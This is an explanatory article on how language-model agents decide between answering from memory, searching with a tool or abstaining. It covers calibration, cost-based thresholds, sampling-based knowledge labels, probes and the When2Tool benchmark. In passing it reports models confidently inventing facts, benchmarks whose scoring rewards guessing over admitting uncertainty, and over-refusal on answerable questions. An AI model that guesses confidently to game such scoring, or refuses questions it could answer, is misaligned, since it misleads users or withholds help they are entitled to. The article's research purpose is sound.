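# Teaching AI agents when to answer from memory, use a tool or abstain

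## The choice between answering, looking up and abstaining

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Such a model will almost certainly name the capital of France correctly, but it may sound just as confident when it gives the wrong birthday for a little-known mathematician. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 600 billion parameters, was asked for the birthday of Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to give a date only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, none in the right season.

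A person who is unsure of a date would look it up or admit to not knowing it. Developers want models to do the same, but only when it makes sense, because a model that searched the web every time it was asked for the capital of France would be slow and expensive, and one that declined every question would be useless.

Models get most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the text of an enormous corpus by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. Parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short, is what a model can then produce from those weights without looking anything up. A model tends to retain facts that appear often in the corpus but not facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right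 after pretraining. The knowledge boundary is the division between the questions a given model reliably answers from memory and those it does not. No one, including the model's developers, knows exactly where that boundary lies.

Two further kinds of training turn the raw text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. When those examples show how to carry out a task, SFT is a form of behavior cloning, or learning by imitating a demonstrator's actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls.

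An agent is a language model that takes actions, over one or more steps, to complete a task. Many of those actions are calls to tools, which are anything outside the model that it can use for information or computation, such as a search engine or a calculator. In *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2026), the model writes some reasoning and then a search query between two markers. Software detects the markers, runs the query against a copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the text. The model then writes either another query (up to five in all) or a final answer. Since the model decides to search by writing text, SFT and RL can change that decision like any other output.

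A tool is necessary when a particular model would fail a particular task without it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built around three weaknesses that tools can make up for: calculations too large to do unaided, facts the model never learned, and procedures with too many steps to follow without error. Most models can multiply 235 by 48 without a calculator, for example, but few can multiply numbers in the trillions.

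An agent can answer a question from memory, call a tool, hedge or abstain. Hedging means answering while stating, in words or as a number, how likely the answer is to be right. Abstaining means declining to answer for lack of sufficient grounds. Over-refusal is abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tracks two quantities: coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gives. Either measure alone is easy to game. For example, a model can usually lower its error rate by answering almost no questions.

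### Calibration and accuracy

A hedge is useful only if the model's stated confidence reflects its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

A model can be well calibrated without being well informed. On a quiz of 100 true-or-false questions, a model that knows nothing about the subject could guess at random and state 50% confidence every time. It would get about 50 right, so its calibration would be perfect, but its answers would be useless. Another model that gets 80 right while stating 99% confidence throughout knows far more but is badly calibrated, because 99% confidence implies one error and it makes twenty. In a more extreme case from Kalai and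 colleagues' formal treatment, a model that assigns equal probability to every possible string passes their calibration check without any knowledge of the language.

### When a guess is worth making

Whether to answer at a given level of confidence depends on what mistakes cost. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong one −c and abstention 0, and let p be the model's chance of being right from memory. (How anyone estimates p is a separate problem, and a hard one.) On average, answering is worth

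p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

which is above zero when p exceeds c/(1 + c). If a mistake costs three times what a right answer earns, then c = 3 and the threshold is 0.75. The model should answer when it has an 80% chance of being right and abstain when it has a 70% chance.

C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1970 for classifiers that may decline doubtful inputs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision under Chow's rule conveniently depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

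Recent papers write the same rule in different ways. Terven and colleagues start from the threshold, τ, and award 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, which is the scale above shrunk by a constant: c = 3 becomes 0.25 and −0.75. Kalai and colleagues turn a desired threshold t into a penalty of t/(1 − t), and propose that tests print both in their instructions. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

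If c is zero, the threshold is also zero, and even a wild guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined are graded this way, with a point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or an "I don't know". On such a test, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. RL rewards can have the same flaw, or they can include a penalty for wrong answers that corrects it.

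Calibration alone does not get a model a good score under the rule. Suppose two models each get 80 of the 100 quiz questions right. The first assigns 80% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 100% to 60 answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other 40, half of them right. Both are perfectly calibrated. With c = 3, the first model answers everything and scores 80 − 60 = 20. The second, whose confidence separates its reliable answers from its guesses, answers 60 questions, abstains on the rest and scores 60. With c = 9, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.9, so the first model abstains on every question and scores 0, while the second still scores 60.

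Hedging leaves the choice of c to the user. An answer at 80% confidence is good enough for settling a bet at dinner, where c might be 1 and the threshold 0.5, but not for choosing a drug dose. The model often cannot know how the answer will be used, which is a reason to state its confidence, provided that confidence is well calibrated.

### Adding a search

Now give the agent a search tool. A search costs 0.1 and finds the answer 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time it visibly finds nothing, and the agent abstains. With c still at 3, searching is worth

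0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.6

Answering from memory is worth 4p − 3, which exceeds the 0.6 from searching only when p is above 0.9. Without search, the threshold was 0.75 because the alternative was abstaining, which is worth zero. Abstaining without searching is never the best choice here, since searching is worth more than zero whatever the value of p.

Everything depends on the word "visibly". Suppose the search returns something plausible every time, the agent cannot tell a good result from a bad one, and it always answers with what it found. It is right 70% of the time, as before, but the other 30% are now mistakes instead of abstentions:

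0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) − 0.1 = −0.3

Using the search engine is now worse than abstaining, even though its success rate and price haven't changed. The agent should therefore not search, but answer from memory when p is above 0.75 and abstain when it is lower.

| Chance of being right from memory | Answer from memory | Abstain | Search, failures visible | Search, failures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
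| 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

Real searches fall somewhere between these cases, and the agent can benefit from searching without being very good at spotting failures. If it recognises a third of the bad results and never discards a good one, searching does as well as abstaining, and if it recognises more than a third, searching does better. If it recognises none of them, the search has to be right more than 77.5% of the time to do better than abstaining.

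The 0.9 threshold for skipping a search is also calculated as if the agent always abstains when a search finds nothing. An agent with p = 0.8 should instead answer from memory, because 0.8 is above the 0.75 needed to answer. If it does, and an empty search is no evidence against what it remembers, searching becomes more attractive and the threshold for skipping it rises to about 0.96.

Gul and colleagues prove that, for the reward they use in training, the best policy answers from memory when its expected accuracy there exceeds the best expected reward from searching. Under their scoring, a wrong answer earns nothing instead of losing points, and searching more than necessary reduces the reward for a right one. If one search halved that reward and succeeded 70% of the time, searching would be worth 0.35, and the agent should answer from memory whenever p was higher than that. When p is between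 0.35 and 0.9, whether the agent should answer from memory depends on how its designers chose to score it, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

### Two estimates, and a different right answer for each model

To choose well, an agent needs to estimate how reliable it is on the question and how reliable the tool is, including how likely the agent is to notice when the tool has failed. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate the two as need and utility, and also consider cost. Need depends on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and how the model will use it. The researchers found utility much harder to predict.

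Using a tool can make an answer worse. Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs, once without web search and once with it. With search, 44% of the 350 descriptions that had been weak or middling improved, but 32% of the 150 that had already been highly accurate got worse.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work in which the rule performed poorly when they were significantly off. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from a wrong decision at (1 + c) times the distance between p and the threshold. With c = 3, a model that answers when it should have abstained loses 0.2 points at p = 0.7 and 2.2 points at p = 0.2. Imprecise estimates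 therefore do little harm when p is close to the threshold, but an agent does much worse if it is confident in answers that are probably wrong.

Models may also fail to use their confidence estimates when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a mistake and found that the models hardly abstained more as it rose from 0.1 to 100. On a very difficult exam, all ten models scored well below zero with penalties of 10 or more. The researchers then decided for the models when to abstain, by applying the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence. Every score improved but remained below zero, the score for always abstaining, because the stated confidence was too high for the rule to work properly.

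Some of this unresponsiveness may come from the wording of the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, under one prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. But 13 of 20 prompts tried on the model produced abstention rates above 80% when the required confidence was 100%. Wang and colleagues had tried an explicit instruction to use confidence in the decision, without similar success.

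Because p differs between models, it can be right for one model to search and for another to answer from memory, even when they have the same question and the same tools. Sun and colleagues ran six models on their tasks with the tools switched off. On the tasks designed to be easy, Qwen3-32B got 82.8% right and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B got 37.0%. With c = 3 and no tool available, answering all the easy tasks would give the larger model an average score of about 0.3 points per task and the smaller one about −1.5.

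Wu and colleagues found a similar split among stronger models. In hindsight, the best policy was to search on 61% of the entity questions for GPT-OSS-120B and 39% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, it searched on 32%, close to the best rate, but it chose the wrong questions. It scored 0.85, the same as with no searches, while the hindsight policy scored 0.94. A training example that demonstrates a search can be right for one model and wasteful or harmful for another, and it is impossible to tell which from the wording of the question.

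## Finding out what a model knows

To teach a model when to search, trainers first have to find out which questions it can already answer from memory. They can't read this off the weights, so they switch off the tools, ask each question several times and grade every answer against a reference answer. They label a question as known to that model if the share of right answers reaches a chosen threshold, and as unknown otherwise.

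Researchers ask a model the same question more than once because its answers vary. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the picks are. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely piece, which is called greedy decoding. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines a model's capability on a question as its average accuracy over every response it might give, and estimates this by grading a limited number of sampled responses. This gives an estimate of p, that model's chance of answering that question correctly from memory.

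Suppose trainers ask a model ten times for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. It gives the right answer, Punta Gorda, three times and names Belmopan, the national capital, seven times, so its estimated accuracy is 0.3. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) took ten samples per question and counted the model as knowing the answer if at least one was right, a threshold of 0.1. By that standard, the model knows the capital of Toledo District. If the threshold were 0.5, it wouldn't, and the training example built from the question would demonstrate abstaining or searching instead of answering.

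The threshold depends on what the label is for. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model that answers with a 0.3 probability of being correct loses 1.8 points on average. Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.1 only when a wrong answer loses a ninth of what a right answer earns, which is hard to justify for most uses of an assistant. A threshold that low makes more sense as a test of whether the model has any knowledge of the fact.

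With ten samples, chance also has a large effect on the label. The table gives the probability that a question is labeled "known" at different levels of the model's true accuracy on it.

| Real accuracy | Threshold 0.1 (one right in ten) | Threshold 0.5 (five right) | Threshold 0.75 (eight right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 65% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 97% | 15% | 0.2% |
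| 0.50 | 99.9% | 62% | 5% |
| 0.80 | over 99.9% | 99% | 68% |

Labels are least stable when the model's real accuracy on a question is near the threshold. If both are 0.1, repeating the test would change the label almost half the time. Raising the threshold moves the problem to other questions, while taking more samples reduces it but requires more compute.

### SLiCK

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) took far more samples and sorted questions into four categories instead of two. They built the method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), to study what happens when fine-tuning examples contain facts the model doesn't know.

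The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. To get usable answers, they began each prompt with four solved examples of the same type, such as four other people's occupations before a question about an occupation. The choice of examples affected the answers, so they used ten sets. With each set they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

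| Category | Greedy answers right, of 10 | Sampled answers right, of 160 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all | any number | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some | any number | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none | at least one | 17% |
| Unknown | none | none | 36% |

The Toledo District question comes from their data. Under greedy decoding, PaLM 2-S answered Belmopan with some sets of examples and Punta Gorda with others, which put the question in the MaybeKnown category.

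Gekhman and colleagues checked these categories indirectly, because nobody has a true list of what a model knows. They fine-tuned the model on other questions and then asked it the ones labelled Unknown. It got at most 3.2% of them right. When they based the labels on fewer than ten sets of examples, that accuracy rose, so the reduced labelling had missed facts the model could produce. The full labelling used 170 answers per question, which took more than 15 million runs of the model across the dataset.

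### Claims inside a long answer

A short question has one answer to grade, but a biography may contain dozens of claims, some known to the model and others not. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) tests each claim separately. A helper model, GPT-5 mini, first splits a human-written response into individual claims. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, pass automatically. Knowledge that a response only implies has to be tested too. Writing a haiku, for example, requires knowing how many lines a haiku has.

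For every remaining claim, the helper writes five differently worded questions that make sense without the original response. The model under test, Qwen3-4B-Base, answers each question twice. The helper then judges whether each of the ten answers entails the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. A claim counts as recalled if it meets two conditions:

- at least two of the five questions draw at least one entailing answer;
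- at most two of the five questions draw any contradicting answer.

For example, a model might be asked five questions, twice each, to test the claim that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If it answers each question once with the Boardwalk and once with another club, the claim fails because all five questions have drawn a contradiction, even though half of the answers are right. But if two questions each draw one right answer and one irrelevant one, two draw only wrong clubs, and the fifth draws only irrelevant answers, the claim passes, even though only two answers support it and four contradict it.

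So the rule is lenient towards vague answers and strict towards specific wrong ones. A model that always names some club has to answer at least three of the five questions correctly both times. If its answers are independent and equally reliable, it is more likely than not to do this only if it is right more than about 71% of the time, a much higher bar than one right answer in ten.

Becker and colleagues applied the test to about 3,500 conversations to decide which claims to cut from training examples. Qwen3-4B-Base recalled 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge.

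### Facts a model stores but fails to produce

All of these methods treat a fact the model cannot produce as one it does not know. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether that is true. They built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on them, collecting eight answers to each question.

The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the point where the answer appears, and either letting it continue the text or asking a direct question about what came next. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They then tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article. For example, two questions asked in different words where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked which band played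 its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four. They ran the recall test both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

| Model | Not stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
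| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The smallest model hadn't stored most of the facts. The largest ones had stored nearly all of them, and mostly failed because they couldn't recall what they had stored. Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

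Completing a Wikipedia paragraph may not prove that a model has stored a fact, since a hundred words of context can help a capable model guess. The researchers tried to keep only facts that the context doesn't give away, and didn't let the models think during the storage test. There is also some evidence that the test is valid. Among facts that models trained to think couldn't recall directly, thinking recovered 40–65% of those that had passed the storage test and less than 20% of those that had failed it.

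Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, though. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, but all four for only about 65%. An agent that has to say where Oasis first played doesn't need to answer the question in reverse.

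*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state. If the classifier ranks answers better than every score based on output, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

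Each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters generated 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. The classifier beat the best output-based score for all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo 1.2%. The reference answer, Volvo Buses, never appeared in 1,000 samples. The researchers show scores for two correct and four wrong answers, which make eight correct-wrong pairs. Ranking by probability ordered three of the pairs correctly, and the classifier ordered all eight correctly. Ten samples would include "Volvo" only about 11% of the time, so the usual test would nearly always label this question unknown.

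On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all questions, although the model had never generated it. An agent can use very little of this knowledge. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right on average. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised this to 23.7%, and accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the reference answers that the model had failed to generate.

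The boundary of what a model knows therefore depends on whether it has to recognise an answer, complete a passage, recall the fact after thinking or recall it at once. An agent deciding whether to search needs the boundary for the way it will run. If trainers label questions with thinking switched off and then deploy GPT-5 with thinking switched on, they will have marked as unknown about a fifth of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' set that the model could recall. Searching for those facts may still be worthwhile even though the model knows them, since thinking also takes time and money.

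### How labels go wrong

Tests that sample a model's answers can mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random has an accuracy of 0.5, and a test with ten samples and a threshold of 0.1 will label the question known 99.9% of the time. Open questions can have the same problem. When PaLM 2-S was asked what Scott McGrew's occupation is, its greedy answers included film director and actor, but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the samples, so the question was labeled WeaklyKnown. The model may have a faint memory of McGrew, or it may have guessed a common job. If a model says "journalist" 2% of the time about anyone, 160 samples will include that answer at least once 96% of the time.

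Guessing seems to affect the SLiCK results. Only 5% of the training questions about which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 52% of those about which record label represents a musician. Countries are better documented, but there are also far fewer to guess from. For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues kept only questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, partly because those are hard to guess.

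Sampling also fails to separate ignorance from false belief. A model that learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Yang and colleagues assume that a wrong answer to a general trivia question is more likely to be made up than learned. That seems reasonable for trivia, but less so for subjects on which the training text is often wrong.

Probing questions can leak the answer. If the helper model generates the question "Did Oasis play its first gig at the Boardwalk?", a model that tends to agree will answer yes, which entails the claim. Becker and colleagues therefore require support from two questions, which protects against one leaking question but not two. They also tolerate a few contradictions, because a question may be so vague that a correct answer seems to conflict with the claim.

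The evidence on wording is mixed. PaLM 2-S's answers varied enough with the examples placed before a question that ten sets of examples gave better labels than fewer did. But Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Those tests compared overall success rates, so they could miss a change of wording that gains as many correct answers as it loses. Such a change would still flip individual labels, which are what trainers use.

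Graders also make mistakes. The simplest grader checks whether an answer matches the reference exactly. In the SLiCK study, Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed this check and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer and 4 were more or less specific than the reference. Right answers are rare on hard questions, so a grader that makes few mistakes overall can still miss most of them. *Inside-Out* reports that exact matching agreed with careful grading on more than 98% of answers but missed between 60% and 81% of the right ones, depending on the type of question. If one right answer is enough to label a question as known, missing that answer can cause the question to be labelled unknown.

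Yang and colleagues use a looser definition, counting a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. That rule allows for extra words, but it would also accept "not Punta Gorda but Belmopan". Many researchers now use another language model to grade responses. In *Inside-Out*, researchers checked a sample of a model's grades by hand. The model had accepted every right answer, but up to 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong, depending on the type of question. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 responses, and the two agreed on 98.2%. Agreement is weaker evidence than a check by hand, since two models can make the same mistake.

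Even an accurate label can become outdated, because it describes the model before training. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used SLiCK to label facts for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and then trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. By the end, it answered about 95% of the Unknown facts correctly, but its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts left out of the training had fallen from a peak of 93% to 78%. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy on the left-out facts held steady, so how quickly labels become outdated depends on what the training teaches.

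Estimates of what a model knows can also go out of date during RL. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, estimates the model's chance of success on each training question from a version saved before the abstention training starts, and bases the reward for abstaining on that estimate. The estimate becomes inaccurate if the model later gets better or worse at the question. Trainers could repeat the test during training, but they would have to make the model answer every time, because an abstention doesn't show whether the answer would have been right.

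## Whether a model can sense the limits of its own knowledge

Trainers can test a model's knowledge by grading its answers against reference answers, but an agent at work has none. To choose well between memory and search, it needs an internal signal that tracks how likely it is to be right. If models already contain such a signal, training may only have to connect it to their behavior; otherwise, training has to create it.

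### Predicting success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of self-assessment on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the first, the model answers a question, then sees its answer and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short-answer tasks, the ratings improved when the researchers also showed the model five of its own sampled answers, which let it compare alternatives.

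The second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", needs only the question, whereas P(True) also needs an answer to evaluate. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, through an extra output, to predict the share that were right.

They scored these predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model knows has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it doesn't, so random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three known questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unknown ones score 0.6 and 0.2, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

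After training on trivia alone, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on supplying the last word of a passage. Training on all four kinds of task raised the last-word score to 0.85. The ability carried over to some new tasks but barely to others, and the probabilities were often too low even where the ranking was good.

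P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model put its chance of knowing the answer at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although the researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without accompanying text. An agent could use a signal like this to decide whether it has searched enough.

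This training adjusted all the model's weights, so it shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, not that the model was doing so before.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Looking inside models gives better evidence that they have a signal of what they know before anyone trains them to assess themselves. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. Some features responded to whether the model recognized a particular athlete or film. The researchers found these features in a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and manipulating the same features in the chat version changed whether it declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the later training repurposed an existing mechanism.

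In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, part of that mechanism is a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while a familiar name activates other features that suppress it. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. When the model continues a text about Batkin outside the assistant format, it makes up an answer and says his sport is pickleball.

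Artificially activating the "known answer" features makes the model invent a sport for Batkin too. The model can also invent answers without interference, because it can recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal. When those features were inhibited, the model declined to answer. An agent that relied on this signal would be most likely to skip a necessary search when asked an obscure question about a famous person.

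This account of the circuit is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Michael Jordan question, and the interventions that did work were generally much stronger than naturally occurring activity.

### When2Tool

Sun and colleagues built their test, When2Tool, to study the whole decision of whether to use a tool, of which recognizing names is only one part. It has 18 environments, each a type of task with its own working tools, and they cover three kinds of weakness a model may have. Five involve calculation, such as finding determinants or testing for primes, five involve knowledge, such as the dates of events or the rules of games, and five involve procedures, such as tracing code or finding a gap between meetings. The last three, one for each kind of weakness, chain three steps so that each result feeds into the next.

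Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. For example, an easy question about dates is when humans first landed on the Moon, a medium one is about the Treaty of Tordesillas, and a hard one is about the "Accord of Velmorath". The researchers invented the accord, so a model can get the answer only from the tool. Without tools, the six models they tested averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones.

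The models used tools too much when they had no instructions about when to use them. On the 750 easy single-step tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

Telling the models to use fewer tools didn't help much. An instruction to use tools "only if necessary" reduced calls by an average of 0.06 per task. Telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls by 0.46 per task, but it lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and by 11.1 points on hard tasks, because the models skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

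Sun and colleagues also asked the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. The two Llama models wrote that they would use one but then failed to produce a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, which reflects its trouble with the format more than its self-knowledge. Reasoning worked better for the Qwen models. Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy.

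Models may be poor at describing themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when a model is asked about its own behavior, its answers are highly consistent but describe other models about as well as they describe the model itself.

### Reading the signal with a probe

Sun and colleagues then looked at the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text, instead of what the models wrote. They ran each training task without tools and labeled it "tool needed" if the model failed. Then they recorded the hidden states at the last piece of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from them, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

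Probes trained on 900 tasks reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 new tasks. This means that when given one task the model could do unaided and one it couldn't, a probe ranked them correctly about nine times out of ten or better. With only 90 training tasks, the AUROC was still above 0.81 on every model.

The researchers turned the probe into a method called Probe&Prefill, which has three steps:

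1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and software copies its hidden states.
2. The probe calculates the probability that the model needs a tool and compares it with a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer tool calls.
3. The software writes the first sentence of the model's response: "I can solve this directly without using a tool" if the probability is below the threshold, or "I need to use a tool for this question" if it is above. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite.

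The probe adds less than a millisecond per task. With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut tool calls by an average of 38% across the six models and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 8.4 points for a similar reduction using the "sparingly" prompt. But the results varied widely between models.

| Model | Tool calls before | Tool calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
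| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 | 2,128 | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2,118 | 1,309 | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 1,227 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 | 1,155 | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 | 2,381 | 79.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 2,871 | 83.1% | 88.3% |

Llama-3.3-70B's improvement raises the average but has little to do with the probe. The other five models lost 3.1 points on average. The opening sentence had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% and whose number of calls barely changed, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. When the software forced the model to follow the sentence, by starting either a tool call or a final answer for it, accuracy at the 0.5 threshold fell to 56.0%.

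Probe&Prefill's advantage over reasoning aloud can also be small. At about 1,025 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 84.8% right with Probe&Prefill and 83.4% with reasoning. Another reasonable alternative to the probe is to ask the model whether it could manage without tools and use the probability it gives to "No". At 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. Confidence stated as a number also did worse than the probe at similar call rates. Fine-tuning on the same tasks raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce calls.

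On the chained tasks, the probe helped some models by making them call tools more often. Llama-3.1-8B had been making too few calls. With the best threshold, it made 35% more calls, and its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty

Sun and colleagues say in their title that agents "already know" when to call tools, but a probe could get the same results by recognizing tasks that are hard for almost any model. A person who knew nothing about a particular model could spot many of the hard tasks in When2Tool from their wording, since they contain twelve-digit numbers, obscure treaties or ciphers with made-up names.

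Two of the paper's checks address this question, but neither settles it. In the first, the researchers trained probes on only three of the five environments in each category, and the probes worked nearly as well as before. But the researchers tested them on all five, so most of the test tasks came from environments the probes had already seen. In the second, they trained a probe for Qwen3-4B-Instruct only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, the model reached 82.2% accuracy with this probe, compared with 84.8% with the probe trained on its own successes and failures. The model-specific labels seem to have helped, but the difficulty probe also had a third fewer training examples and had seen no medium tasks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't rule out surface cues.

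Another check would be to train a classifier on the text of the task, with no access to the model. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports this comparison for a related problem, predicting which tool a request calls for. A text encoder given only the request did about as well as the hidden states.

The signal was also weaker on ordinary questions, whose wording contains fewer clues. Sun and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.95 on When2Tool, where it was trained, but only 0.67 to 0.80 on six public question sets. New probes trained on each set's own questions scored between 0.64 and 0.84. A shortage of training examples probably doesn't explain these lower scores, since most of the new probes had 250 examples and 225 had been enough to reach 0.93 on When2Tool.

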